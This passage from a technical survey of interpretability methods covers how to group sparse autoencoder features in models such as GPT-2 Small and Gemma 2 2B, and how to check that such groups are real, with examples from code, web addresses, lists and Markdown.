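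Features for 30 and 60 characters into a line of text might lie on the same curve without ever firing on the same token. A search based on same-token firing would miss them, while a search based on direction could link them through the features in between. Conversely, features for code blocks and indentation could fire together constantly but point in unrelated directions, because they carry different information.

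In GPT-2 Small, Engels and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 groups, and inspected about half of them by hand. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. Their Mistral 7B dictionary had 65,536 features, too many for them to run spectral clustering easily, so they used a simpler graph:

1. Link each feature to the two features with the most similar decoder vectors.
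2. Remove links with a cosine similarity below 0.5.
3. Treat each connected piece as a group.

This gave about 2,700 groups of 2 to 1,000 features for layer 8. The number of neighbours in step 1 hardly affected whether a weekday group appeared, but the cut-off in step 2 did. A low cut-off merged the weekday features into one huge group, and a high one split them up.

To see what a group represented, Engels and colleagues reconstructed the model's activations from that group's features alone and plotted the result with PCA. They made roughly 2,000 of these plots for Mistral 7B. Each took up to 20 minutes, so making them one after another could take up to four weeks. They found the days and months again but no other clear cases.

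They also developed two automatic tests for groups that form a genuine multi-dimensional shape. One checks whether the plot breaks down into independent dimensions, and the other checks whether the points usually lie near zero along some direction. The weekday group ranked ninth of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2 Small on the two tests combined, so the tests can at least shorten the list of groups to inspect.

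HDBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and labels everything else as noise, so it doesn't force every feature into a group. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* describes running it on decoder vectors with a minimum group size of three. The algorithm labelled more than 90 per cent of features as noise in every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Even in the best layer of GPT-2 Small, it grouped only about 35 per cent of features.

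The groups it did find were coherent. One contained 17 features for compass directions, including four for north, so the method can group features that a large dictionary has split. Another contained 11 features that fired on recipes, two of which an automatic labeller had described as responding to punctuation or special characters. If the grouping is right, these two may respond to punctuation only in recipes, and a researcher looking for general punctuation features would want to exclude them.

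Engels and colleagues suggest combining direction and firing by scoring each pair of features by the larger of its cosine similarity and its Jaccard score. This would keep pairs related in either way, but it would also add links, so accidental bridges like newline would become more common.

### Grouping by effect

To leave out features that have no effect on the output, a researcher can group by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each feature's contribution to a prediction. The attribution of feature i on one prompt is

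aᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where aᵢ is how strongly the feature fires and dᵢ is its decoder vector. The vector g is the gradient of some chosen quantity with respect to the model's activation. For a study of brackets, that quantity could be the logit of `)` minus the logit of `]`. The researcher calculates attributions on many prompts, correlates them for each pair of features, and then applies one of the graph methods above. A feature that fires on brackets without affecting which one comes next will have attributions near zero.

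Clarke and colleagues cite a 2024 project that defined features as co-occurring when their attributions were correlated. The project tested whether steering the model with two co-occurring features at once had a different effect from steering with a random pair.

Unrelated features can still have correlated attributions. All the features at one position in a prompt share the same gradient, so if the gradient is larger on some prompts than on others, the attributions of unrelated features will grow and shrink together. Small samples can also produce correlations by chance. With 200 unrelated features and 50 prompts, roughly 20 of the 19,900 pairs would have a correlation stronger than 0.45 in either direction. The groups also apply only to the prediction the researcher chose, because features that matter for closing a round bracket may not matter for closing a string.

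An older method uses gradients to group predictions rather than features. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn many separate skills, which they called quanta. To look for these, they calculated how each prediction's loss would change with the model's parameters and clustered predictions with similar gradients, reasoning that predictions that depend on the same parameters probably use the same skill. This method requires no dictionary, but the gradients are large. Even in the smallest model they studied, from the Pythia family, each prediction's gradient has 19 million values, one for every parameter outside the embeddings.

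For syntax, such clusters could separate line breaks that end a full line from those that follow a heading. A researcher could then search for the features active in each cluster. The clusters are only approximate, though. Michaud and colleagues found that predictions of a given token usually improved at several different sizes as models grew, which suggests that most predictions draw on more than one skill.

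### Learning the relations during training

The methods so far look for groups in a finished dictionary. Other researchers train dictionaries with relations between features built in. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, gave each feature in an SAE a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 child features. The small SAE runs only when its parent feature fires, and only the most active child is used. A parent feature for marriage, for example, had children for divorce and engagement.

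Training minimises the error of the full reconstruction plus a tenth of the error when the parents alone reconstruct the activations, so the parents have to be useful without their children. Smaller penalties encourage sparsity and keep the parents distinct. Because only a few parents are active on each token, the children add little computation. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE.

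A general feature for opening brackets could have children for round, square and curly ones. But only one child can be active at a time, so the parent couldn't have one child active for the bracket's type and another for its depth. Muchane and colleagues also trained their dictionary on Wikipedia articles, which gave it little chance to learn the syntax of code.

A stricter limit is that each child has only one parent. A feature for commas in a list inside a function call would need two, one for the list and one for the call. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, describe an adaptive graph SAE in which a feature can have any number of parents, including none. The method accepts a set of parents for a feature only if it passes several tests:

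- All the parents fire on most of the tokens where the child fires.
- Their combined contribution to the reconstruction resembles the child's.
- The child still improves the reconstruction when the parents are already active.
- The complete set does better than smaller or different sets.

Training then alternates between finding parents and adjusting the dictionary to fit them, until neither changes much. In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 65 per cent of the 30,718 active features had no relations. Of the 7,091 with a parent, 23.55 per cent had more than one, and a tree would leave out at least one parent for each of these.

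One feature that fired on references to appellants in court cases had three parents: one for appeal proceedings, one for words such as "appeal" and "appellant", and one for parties to a lawsuit. The child fired on 484 tokens and all three parents fired together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. But the child fired on at most 38 per cent of the tokens where any one parent fired. Pairwise scores would not have shown how closely the child matched the combination of parents.

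Shen and colleagues tested whether sampled parent-child relations between features held on new text, whether the child feature added information, and whether a language model rated the relation as meaningful. About 70 per cent passed all three tests, compared with 41 per cent of relations found after training in an ordinary SAE. The third test is the fairer comparison because the first two resemble what the training optimises. The lead on that test was smaller, at 77 to 69 per cent for features with one parent and 75 to 58 per cent for features with several.

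Some of the benefit doesn't require training a new dictionary. On one fixed SAE, judging each set of parent features together instead of one link at a time raised the share of multi-parent relations that held on new text from 35 to 66 per cent. A researcher with a public dictionary could therefore use the same tests to check, for example, whether a feature for closing quotes depends on both a string feature and a function-call feature.

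### Comparing the surrounding tokens

Two features can do similar jobs without firing together or pointing in the same direction. For example, one might fire on function arguments in Python and another on those in JavaScript. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tried to group such features by the pattern of tokens around where they fire.

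For each feature, the procedure built a graph of the 30 most frequent tokens near the feature's strong firings. It linked two tokens if they appeared within the same short window at least three times, and labelled each token by how often it occurred with the others. It then replaced each label with a weighted average of its neighbours' labels, repeating this step three times in total, and compared features by how many tokens had each final label. This is a variant of the Weisfeiler-Lehman method for comparing graphs. Because it ignores the tokens' identities, it can match two patterns that use different symbols.

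The researchers divided 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small into ten groups of 91 to 484. The text was a synthetic mixture of code, web addresses, lists of data and prose. Two groups stood out for code, with Python keywords, operators and brackets making up about a third of their most frequent tokens. The groups changed little when the researchers repeated the analysis on generated Python code.

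The evidence that the token graphs help is weak. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues labelled each feature by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, letters or numbers, and measured how often a feature's label matched the most common label in its group. The token graphs scored 0.760, but about three quarters of the features were labelled as symbols, so putting every feature in one group would score about 0.75. A simpler method, comparing how often each token appeared near each feature, scored 0.854.

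The token graphs found one group dominated by letters that clustering by decoder vectors missed, but the simpler token counts found such groups more cleanly. Token graphs also require comparing every pair of features, which takes a lot of computation for a full dictionary. Counting nearby tokens is the better first step, and token graphs are worth trying only if the order or arrangement of symbols seems to matter.

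### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the question and on how large a group of features is needed to answer it. The group sizes below come from the studies above and would change with other settings.

| Method | Input | Size of group | Suitable question about syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded graph | Firings on the same token | 2 to 200 features | Which features fire together at a closing bracket? |
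| Community detection | Firings in the same sample of text | 4 features or more | Which features make up a type of layout, such as a table? |
| Spectral clustering of firings | Firings in the same 256-token block | Thousands of features | Which features respond to code rather than prose? |
| Clustering of decoder vectors | The dictionary's weights | 2 to about 1,000 features | Which features divide up one quantity, such as position in a line? |
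| Correlated attributions | Firings and gradients on chosen prompts | Depends on the cut-off | Which features help the model choose between `)` and `]`? |
| Clustering of gradients | Gradients of the loss for each prediction | Sets of predictions, not features | Which line breaks does the model predict in the same way? |
| Hierarchical SAE | Activations, with a new dictionary | One parent and 16 or 64 children | Which kinds of bracket does a general bracket feature cover? |
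| Adaptive graph SAE | Activations, with a new dictionary | A feature and its parents | Does a feature need both a string and a function call? |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman analysis | Tokens near each feature's firings | 91 to 484 features | Which features have similar surroundings in different programming languages? |

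## Groups found on code, lists and web addresses

Researchers have found groups of features on code and other formatted text that range in size from five features to thousands. The large groups show little more than which documents their features tend to activate on. Some of the small groups correspond to a property that a reader can name, such as position in a web address or a missing space.

### The code and mathematics lobe

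Li and colleagues found their lobe for code and mathematics in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where 41 of the dictionary's roughly 16,000 features were active on an average token. When they divided the dictionary in two, roughly half the features went to a lobe most active on code and mathematics, and the rest to one for English prose. Dividing it in three left the code lobe mostly intact but split the English lobe into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and one for long scientific papers.

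The even split reflects how spectral clustering works and doesn't mean that half the features respond to code. Better evidence for the lobe is that it appears with all five co-occurrence measures, which makes it unlikely to result from the choice of formula. But all five measures use the same counts, so the lobe could still result from the choice of text or dictionary.

For each block of text, Li and colleagues recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features firing. Using the share rather than the number keeps a large lobe from ranking first in every block. If 400 of 8,000 features fire in one lobe (5 per cent) and 300 of 4,000 in another (7.5 per cent), the smaller lobe ranks first. One lobe ranked first disproportionately often on code and mathematics, so they named it after those documents.

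This procedure can't identify what in the documents activates the lobe. Code and mathematics both contain many brackets, digits, operators and short lines, and relatively few ordinary sentences. A lobe that responded to any one of these would get the same name. Running the procedure on mathematics written out in words, or on long comments taken from code, would help separate these possibilities.

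Li and colleagues used adjusted mutual information to measure how well the lobes matched clusters based on vector direction. This score is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. They then shuffled the cluster labels to see what scores chance would produce. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the mean shuffled score.

As another check, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80 per cent of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector, then tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random vectors.

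These figures leave almost no doubt that lobe and direction are related, but they don't measure how closely. The standard deviation here is the spread of results that chance produces, which is tiny with thousands of features. Suppose two methods each divide 16,384 features into equal halves and agree on 64 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The mutual information would be about 950 standard deviations above the shuffled average, even though they disagree about more than a third of the features.

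Random vectors are also a weak baseline. They contain no information about when a feature fires, so the classifier would do better on real vectors if direction reflected any difference between the lobes, even if that difference was only how often their features fire. Comparing individual features gives some finer evidence, as those with similar decoder vectors tended to have a higher phi than random pairs, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0.

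Li and colleagues write that they have not explained why this structure forms. The model's activations on code may all share a component that every code feature has to help reconstruct. The features would then point in similar directions whether or not they had related functions.

### Position in a web address

Clarke and colleagues found a much smaller group in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using a dictionary of 24,576 features. The group's five features fire mostly in links to social media, on the characters that follow the site's name. In a Twitter link ending in `/e2zNEIdX`, they fire on pieces of `e2zNEIdX`, most of which are only one or two characters long.

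To find out what distinguished the five features, Clarke and colleagues applied PCA to their activation strengths on single-character tokens. The plot separated the tokens by their distance from the start of the string. Most of the features were strongest in a different part of the string, so their relative strengths indicate roughly how far along a token is. Very few strings were longer than ten characters, so there is little evidence beyond that point.

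A few features that fire on overlapping stretches of a string can mark more positions than there are features. In an invented example, one feature weakens along the string while another strengthens. Their strengths are 4 and 1 at the third character, 2.5 each at the fourth, and 1 and 4 at the fifth. The ratio of the two strengths is different at each of these positions, so it can tell them apart. A record of only which features fired could not, because both fire at all three.

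One of the five features doesn't fit this account because it fires mostly on lower-case letters. It was presumably grouped with the others because such letters are common in these strings. Labeling all five "position features" because they were grouped together would therefore mislabel this one.

Clarke and colleagues had not yet confirmed how accurately the group measures position. They proposed comparing a classifier given only the features' strengths with one given the model's own activations. If the first could distinguish about ten positions, the five features together would carry more information than a simple list of five stretches. A wider dictionary might instead have one feature per position, and then the mixture would result more from the dictionary's size than from GPT-2 Small itself.

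It is also unclear whether the model uses the information. Knowing the position within the string would help to predict where a link ends, because many sites use strings of a fixed length in their links. Clarke and colleagues did not test whether the model uses the position in this way.

Other groups seem to represent a quantity only through how strongly their features activate. In the Gemma 2 2B group for the words "two" to "ten", the strengths of two features vary with the size of the number. The group doesn't activate on digits such as `2`, so it is unlikely to help the model keep count in a numbered list.

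### Hubs and spokes

In some groups, one feature fires with each of the others, which rarely fire with one another. Clarke and colleagues call this one feature the hub and the others spokes. Their clearest example is a group of eight features for days of the week in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small.

The example depends on GPT-2's tokenizer joining a space to the word that follows. "Friday" in the middle of a sentence is usually a token with a leading space, but at the start of a line, or straight after a quotation mark or bracket, it is a different token without the space.

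Seven of the eight features are spokes, one for each day of the week. A spoke fires on its day with or without a leading space, and more weakly on abbreviations such as "Fri". The eighth feature, the hub, fires about as strongly as the spoke when the token has no leading space. In a PCA plot of the eight features' activation strengths, the days form a ring in calendar order, and the tokens without a leading space form a separate ring.

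The hub looks like a second feature for Tuesday when examined alone, because it fires mainly on "Tuesday" tokens. Its connection with the missing space is visible only when it is plotted with the other seven features. An automatic labeller that processes one feature at a time would probably miss this formatting property. The arrangement also saves features, since eight cover fourteen combinations of day and spacing.

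A researcher who removes weak links can easily disconnect a hub from its spokes. Suppose a text contains each day's name 100 times, 20 of them without a space. Each spoke fires on all 100 uses of its day's name, and the hub fires on the 20 uses of each name without a space, or 140 in total. The Jaccard score is 20/220, or about 0.09, between the hub and each spoke, and zero between any two spokes. A threshold of 0.10 would break the group into eight isolated features.

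Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern for months, again with a hub for the missing space. The dictionary has a feature for May, but it stands alone and is not a spoke in this group. Other hubs in the same layer separate British "-ise" from American "-ize", "-ist" from "-ism", and words such as "German" from their plurals. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature seems to separate past from present, others separate "start" from "begin", and another separates "high" and "low" from forms such as "higher" and "lowest".

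The GPT-2 hubs are weak evidence of much grammatical processing because they come from the model's earliest layer. Li and colleagues note that many early features in Gemma 2 2B correspond to a single token. If the same is true of GPT-2 Small, its hubs may mostly reflect spelling and tokenization.

Looking at features together also changed the interpretation of a group for "first", "second", "third" and so on in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B. Three of its features seem to respond to "first" when examined alone. Clarke and colleagues wrote prompts with equal numbers of each word from "zeroth" to "tenth", and on these only one of the three still favoured "first". The other two fired about equally on all the words. The group as a whole separated the words clearly only up to "fourth" or "fifth".

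Features may also fire together because a word is ambiguous. Five features in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small distinguish uses of "how". Some fire when "how" expresses degree, as in "how difficult this issue is", others when it expresses manner, and others when it opens a question. Several fire at once in "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this co-activation may represent the model's uncertainty.

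Code has similar ambiguities. The character `<` can open an HTML tag or mean "less than", so features for both might fire until later tokens make the meaning clear. A co-activation score can't show whether two features fire together because both properties are present or because the model hasn't yet resolved which one applies. Comparing clear cases with ambiguous ones would help to distinguish these explanations.

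### Features labelled as lists

Researchers have published many labels for list-related features but hardly any measurements of which features fire together on lists. Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each feature in many dictionaries, has at least six features from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B whose labels mention lists. Five come from the Llama Scope dictionary with 131,072 features and the sixth from the one with 32,768. GPT-4o mini wrote all six labels.

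| Feature page | Width | Automatic label | Share of tokens | Tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia 124883 | 131,072 | Structured elements related to lists and enumeration | 0.014% | "bullet", "list", "item" |
| Neuronpedia 76263 | 131,072 | Bullet points or list markers | 0.006% | Unrelated fragments |
| Neuronpedia 39814 | 131,072 | List formatting in documents | 0.014% | Unrelated fragments |
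| Neuronpedia 87592 | 131,072 | Items and questions in a list format | 0.003% | "none", "None", "NONE" |
| Neuronpedia 71964 | 131,072 | Lists or enumerated sequences | 0.006% | Unrelated fragments |
| Neuronpedia 6107 | 32,768 | References to lists, rankings or collections | 0.032% | "list" in several languages |

The last column lists the tokens whose scores a feature would raise most if its decoder vector went straight to the output, skipping the later layers. By this measure, feature 6107 promotes the word "list", so it may respond to text about lists rather than to their layout. Feature 124883 also promotes words, such as "bullet", rather than the bullet character. The column provides no evidence for the labels of the three features that promote unrelated fragments. The labels could still be right, since a feature in layer 17 can affect the output through later layers.

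Feature 76263 fires on only 6 tokens in 100,000. A feature that fired on every bullet or list number would probably fire more often, so this one probably responds only to some narrower set of markers, which would make its label too broad.

Labels also depend on which model writes them. On Neuronpedia, Claude 3.7 Sonnet labels one feature in layer 25 as lists with indentation or bullet points, while GPT-4o mini labels it only "punctuation marks". The tokens it promotes suggest a third interpretation, since most are dots or brackets followed by line breaks. The two models gave more similar labels to a Neuronpedia feature in layer 15. GPT-4o mini described it as structured formats and lists of elements or instructions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet described it as markers that introduce learning objectives or steps in instructional text.

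Similar labels don't show that features co-activate. Features 124883 and 39814 fire equally often, but they could fire on exactly the same tokens or have no tokens in common. For instance, the wide dictionary might have split a broader list feature into narrower ones, with these two covering different kinds of list. Feature 76263 is rarer, so its Jaccard score with 124883 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.43. The features' pages have a panel for features with similar vectors but none for features that fire together.

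Measuring the co-activation would not take much text. The pages list a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. At the stated rates, feature 124883 would fire about 440 times in a sample of that size and feature 76263 about 190 times. If the two were independent, the expected number of tokens on which both fire would be only 0.03, so a few dozen joint firings would be strong evidence of a link.

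### What has been measured on Markdown and tables

No published work appears to measure co-activation among features for bullets, numbering or headings. The closest result comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that mainly concerns line breaks. It used 20 synthetic Markdown tables to look for features that fire on the separators between cells, and found one family of features specialised for particular rows and another for particular columns.

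If the row features and column features both fire at every separator, one of each would be enough to locate a cell. A table with ten rows and six columns would need 16 features instead of 60, and row features would regularly co-activate with column features. But the published plot for the row features covers only separators in the first column, so it doesn't show whether the same features fire further along the row. Twenty synthetic tables are also too few to show how the row and column features behave on real documents, where cells vary in length and some are empty.

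The same study shows the risk of interpreting features too quickly. Some of its features look like plain newline features in a handful of examples. Closer analysis showed that they help the model predict what comes after a line break, particularly when the line ended early, as many lines in lists do.

*SteerRM* (2026) looked for features associated with Markdown in reward models, which score a language model's answers. It compared two versions of each answer with matched content, one in Markdown and one in plain text. For each feature, it averaged the activation over all the ordinary tokens in each version and took the difference. It then ranked the features by the size and consistency of this difference and kept the top ones across all layers. Researchers could extend this method to lists.

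Matching the content removes much of the subject matter's influence, which a comparison between unrelated documents can't do. But the method scores each feature separately. One feature might respond to bold text and another to bullets, and both would rank highly even if they never fired together. The averages also discard where in the answer each feature fired. A researcher could instead calculate phi between the highest-ranking features, token by token, on the Markdown versions of the matched texts.

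Even with measured activations, features that track full stops can be hard to distinguish from those that track newlines. Sun and colleagues found this in Gemma 2 2B, where they identified the position features by correlating them with the positions of text boundaries and counted a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 as a match. They suspect that some of these dense features mix two related signals in the model. Lists whose items don't end in full stops would be a useful test, because their newlines don't follow full stops.

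### Features that respond to content

A feature that fires reliably on markup may have nothing to do with syntax. In the Anthropic research note *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) studied pictures made of text. Some were ASCII art, which arranges characters into an image, and others were SVG files, which describe shapes in code. The researchers removed any comments that identified the picture or its parts.

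In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one feature fired on the eyes of an ASCII face, the circles used as eyes in an SVG face, and descriptions of eyes in several languages. These inputs share almost no formal structure. Someone who looked only at SVG code could easily have mistaken it for a feature for small `<circle>` elements.

Whether the feature fired depended on the surrounding text. A lone `@` did not activate it, but two `@` signs did after an underscore and a pair of slashes had outlined the top of a head. In SVG, the feature stopped firing when the researchers moved the code for the eyes ahead of the rest of the drawing, including the circle for the face, even though the finished picture would look much the same. The model processes text from start to end, so when it reached the eyes, it had not yet processed a face to relate them to.

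A drawing of a dog gave similar results in the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Features for eyes, nose and mouth fired on both the dog's SVG code and the ASCII face. When Tarng and colleagues moved the mouth's curves away from the eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. They leave open whether this happened because the rectangle resembles a mouth or because its code now came soon after the eyes.

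They also changed features while Sonnet 4.5 was drawing. One feature promotes the word "smile". Pushing it to negative values turned a smiling SVG face into a frowning one, and an intermediate value gave a straight mouth. The same feature produced a frown in ASCII. A feature for "cat" added ears, whiskers and a muzzle. These features affect the content of a drawing in more than one notation, though the experiments do not show how the model gets from the characters to the idea of an eye or a smile.

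Anthropic asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, and its evidence is selected examples rather than counts over many drawings. The note still gives a reason to vary the content of a corpus when looking for groups. In a collection of SVG faces, features for eyes and mouths would co-activate with features for circles, curves and closing tags, and a clustering method might put them all in one markup group. Adding charts and diagrams that use the same elements would separate them, because the tag features should keep firing while the face features should mostly stop.

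## Checking that a group is real

A clustering method can group features that the model doesn't use as a unit. The links between them may come from how the dictionary divides up the activations or from repeated text in the corpus, and either problem is easy to miss when the group has a plausible label. Checking for these problems doesn't require intervening on the model, so it makes sense to do it before the slower causal tests. The checks assume that special tokens have already been excluded from the counts and that dense features are treated separately.

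### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Dictionaries don't always have one feature for each property of the text, and the mismatch can create or remove co-activation.

Because of feature splitting, a wide dictionary might have separate features for `(`, `[` and `{` where a narrower one has a single feature for opening brackets. Few tokens contain more than one kind of bracket, so counting co-activations on the same token would show almost no link between the three features. Counting over long blocks would show a strong link, because most programs use all three brackets. Neither count shows that the features are pieces of one property.

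Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a split of this kind in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They trained a linear classifier to recognise both kinds of token from the single best feature, then the best two, and so on. The classifier's score jumped when they added the second feature, which suggests that each feature carries part of the same property. The HTML tag `<li` was one of the texts that activated the lower-case feature, so someone who looked only at web pages could have mistaken it for a feature for list items.

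Absorption stops a general feature from firing where a more specific one fires. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for opening brackets and another for the bracket straight after `print`. Both should fire on the bracket in `print(`. But the SAE can add the general direction to the specific feature's decoder vector, so that only the specific feature fires. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, this reduces the sparsity penalty from 2λ to √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, without making the reconstruction less accurate. The researcher then sees no co-activation between two features that should fire together.

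In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector has a component in the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much in that direction. When the researchers removed that component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. They found this pattern, which they call absorption, in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

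To test a bracket feature for absorption, a researcher can train a linear classifier to detect opening brackets from the raw activations, then inspect the tokens where the classifier detects a bracket but the feature does not fire. If a more specific feature fires on those tokens and its decoder vector has a component in the classifier's direction, the specific feature has probably absorbed the bracket feature.

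Hedging occurs when a dictionary is too narrow to give each property its own feature. For example, a dictionary might have a feature for indentation but none for function bodies. Because the two usually occur together, training can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing part of the function-body direction into the indentation feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with a toy SAE that had one feature for two properties. The rarer property occurred only when the common one did, and in a fifth of those cases. The learned feature contained about a quarter as much of the rarer property as of the common one.

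If a dictionary lacks a feature for some property, several other features may each pick up part of it, which is called hedging. Those features may then fire together whenever the property is present, even if their names describe unrelated properties. Adding features to the dictionary and continuing training tests for this. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 features at a time and measured how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. If the links between a group's features weaken as their decoder vectors shift, hedging probably helped to create those links.

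Absorption gets worse as SAE dictionaries widen and hedging gets worse as they narrow, so no width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope 2, reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner levels are in effect narrow dictionaries.

### What happens as dictionaries widen

Clarke and colleagues found that features in wider GPT-2 Small dictionaries fired together less often and formed smaller groups. Part of this is expected from the number of possible pairs alone. The number of features firing on each token levelled off at about 30, which makes about 435 pairs, but doubling the width quadruples the number of possible pairs. The average pair therefore fires together a quarter as often, even if all the features are independent.

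The comparison with chance is better evidence. Pairs that fired together more often than independence predicts also became less common in wider dictionaries. Group sizes are harder to compare because the search finds a different threshold for each dictionary.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that co-activation occurs mainly in small dictionaries with coarse features. This is plausible for the narrowest dictionaries. The smallest has 768 features and is no wider than GPT-2 Small's residual stream, so hedging is likely to be severe.

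A wide dictionary may also split one structure into features that rarely fire together. For example, a narrow dictionary might cover position in an 80-character line with five broad features that often fire together, while a wide one might use 40 narrow features, few of which fire on the same token. The group would then disappear from the co-activation counts, even though the model still represented position as a single quantity.

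Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when an SAE would do this. They treat training as a way of sharing out a fixed number of dictionary features, N, among the structures in the activations, so as to minimise

Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often structure i occurs, nᵢ is the number of features assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains. A property that is either on or off needs only one feature. On a feature manifold, such as a circle or curve, each extra feature may reduce the loss a little more. The SAE may then keep adding features to a common manifold instead of learning rarer properties.

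The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose the loss on each manifold falls as n^−β, where n is the number of features representing it, and the i-th most common structure has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α). If β is smaller than α, the number of structures that an SAE with N features learns grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, making the dictionary ten times as wide yields only 6.8 times as many structures. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case where only the most common structure was a manifold. A dictionary of 100 million features captured about 3 million structures, because most of the features represented the manifold.

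Michaud and colleagues' experiments with real SAEs on artificial data gave mixed results. When the data lay on a circle, the SAEs divided it into ever shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of features. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide the shape like this, and extra features soon stopped reducing the loss. They leave open which case is closer to the activations of real models.

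A wide dictionary can therefore split a genuine structure, but nobody has shown that this explains the results in GPT-2 Small. The question is easier to answer for one group at a time. A researcher can collect the wide-dictionary features that fire on the same tokens as the narrow-dictionary group and compare their decoder vectors. If the vectors form a chain, each nearly parallel to the next, the wide dictionary has probably split one manifold. If the vectors point in unrelated directions and the features respond to different properties, the narrow-dictionary group was probably a blend. Groups that represent a quantity, such as position in a web address, are the most likely to be split.

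### Text that the corpus repeats

Code files contain a lot of copied text. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 files in a sample begin with the same software licence. Features for comment markers, legal wording and years would then fire together in 600 copies of the same passage. The group's strongest examples would look almost identical. Recounting after removing licence headers and duplicate files would show whether the group depends on them.

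Whitespace has a similar effect. Two features that both fire on the token for eight spaces will co-activate in almost any indented code. To detect this, a researcher can calculate how evenly a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If s_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ_t s_t log₂ s_t

The entropy of the distribution of tokens a feature fires on is 0 bits if it fires on only one token, and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. If the features in a group all have low entropy and fire on the same tokens, the next step is to reformat the code with tabs or a different indent. This changes the whitespace tokens but not the program's structure, so the features in a group that tracks nesting should still fire together.

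### Matched texts and surface cues

Researchers can also compare code with texts that have the same content in another form, as *SteerRM* did with Markdown. The forum post *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* describes a test with 241 sets of matched texts. The test paired Python code with pseudocode and presented most other topics in three forms. The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B and looked for specialist features, which fire much more strongly on one kind of text than on others.

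The specialists depended mostly on a text's form. Two forms of the same topic shared few specialists, with an average Jaccard score of 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the pairs shared none. But across all the features' activations, texts with the same topic were more similar than texts with different topics. In GPT-2 Small, the average cosine similarity was 0.50 for the same topic and 0.14 for different ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the gap was only 0.13.

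These results suggest that features in a large group found on code may activate together because the files share a subject, even if some of the features respond to syntax. The study is small, and its author reports only moderate confidence in the method. Choosing features that stand out on one kind of text may also favour features that respond to form.

Pseudocode differs from code in both vocabulary and syntax, so this comparison can't separate the two. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a few words can account for a feature that seems much more abstract. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated worked reasoning from ordinary text. They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the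 combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded, some only weakly. In the 14 combinations that they report in most detail, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features responded strongly.

Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that might explain it, wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and rephrased genuine reasoning to avoid the pattern. None of the features passed, and many fired on set phrases such as "Let's break down".

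The sparsity penalty may favour phrases that recur in most examples. Such a phrase produces one strong, stable signal, which the penalty leaves mostly intact. Reasoning takes many forms, so its effect may be spread thinly over many directions, as small activations that the penalty removes.

For syntax, the token itself may be the property of interest. A feature that fires on every `(` detects that character, but it isn't evidence that the model tracks which brackets are still open. Ma and colleagues also note that they tested only single features, and that several features together might carry information that none carries alone. Researchers should therefore test a group's combined activations as well as each member's.

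The distance between words in a sentence is another surface cue. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. These probes are linear maps meant to place words so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The probes were more likely to link words that were close together in the sentence. Separating a subject from its verb by a few adverbs reduced accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and deep nesting also reduced it.

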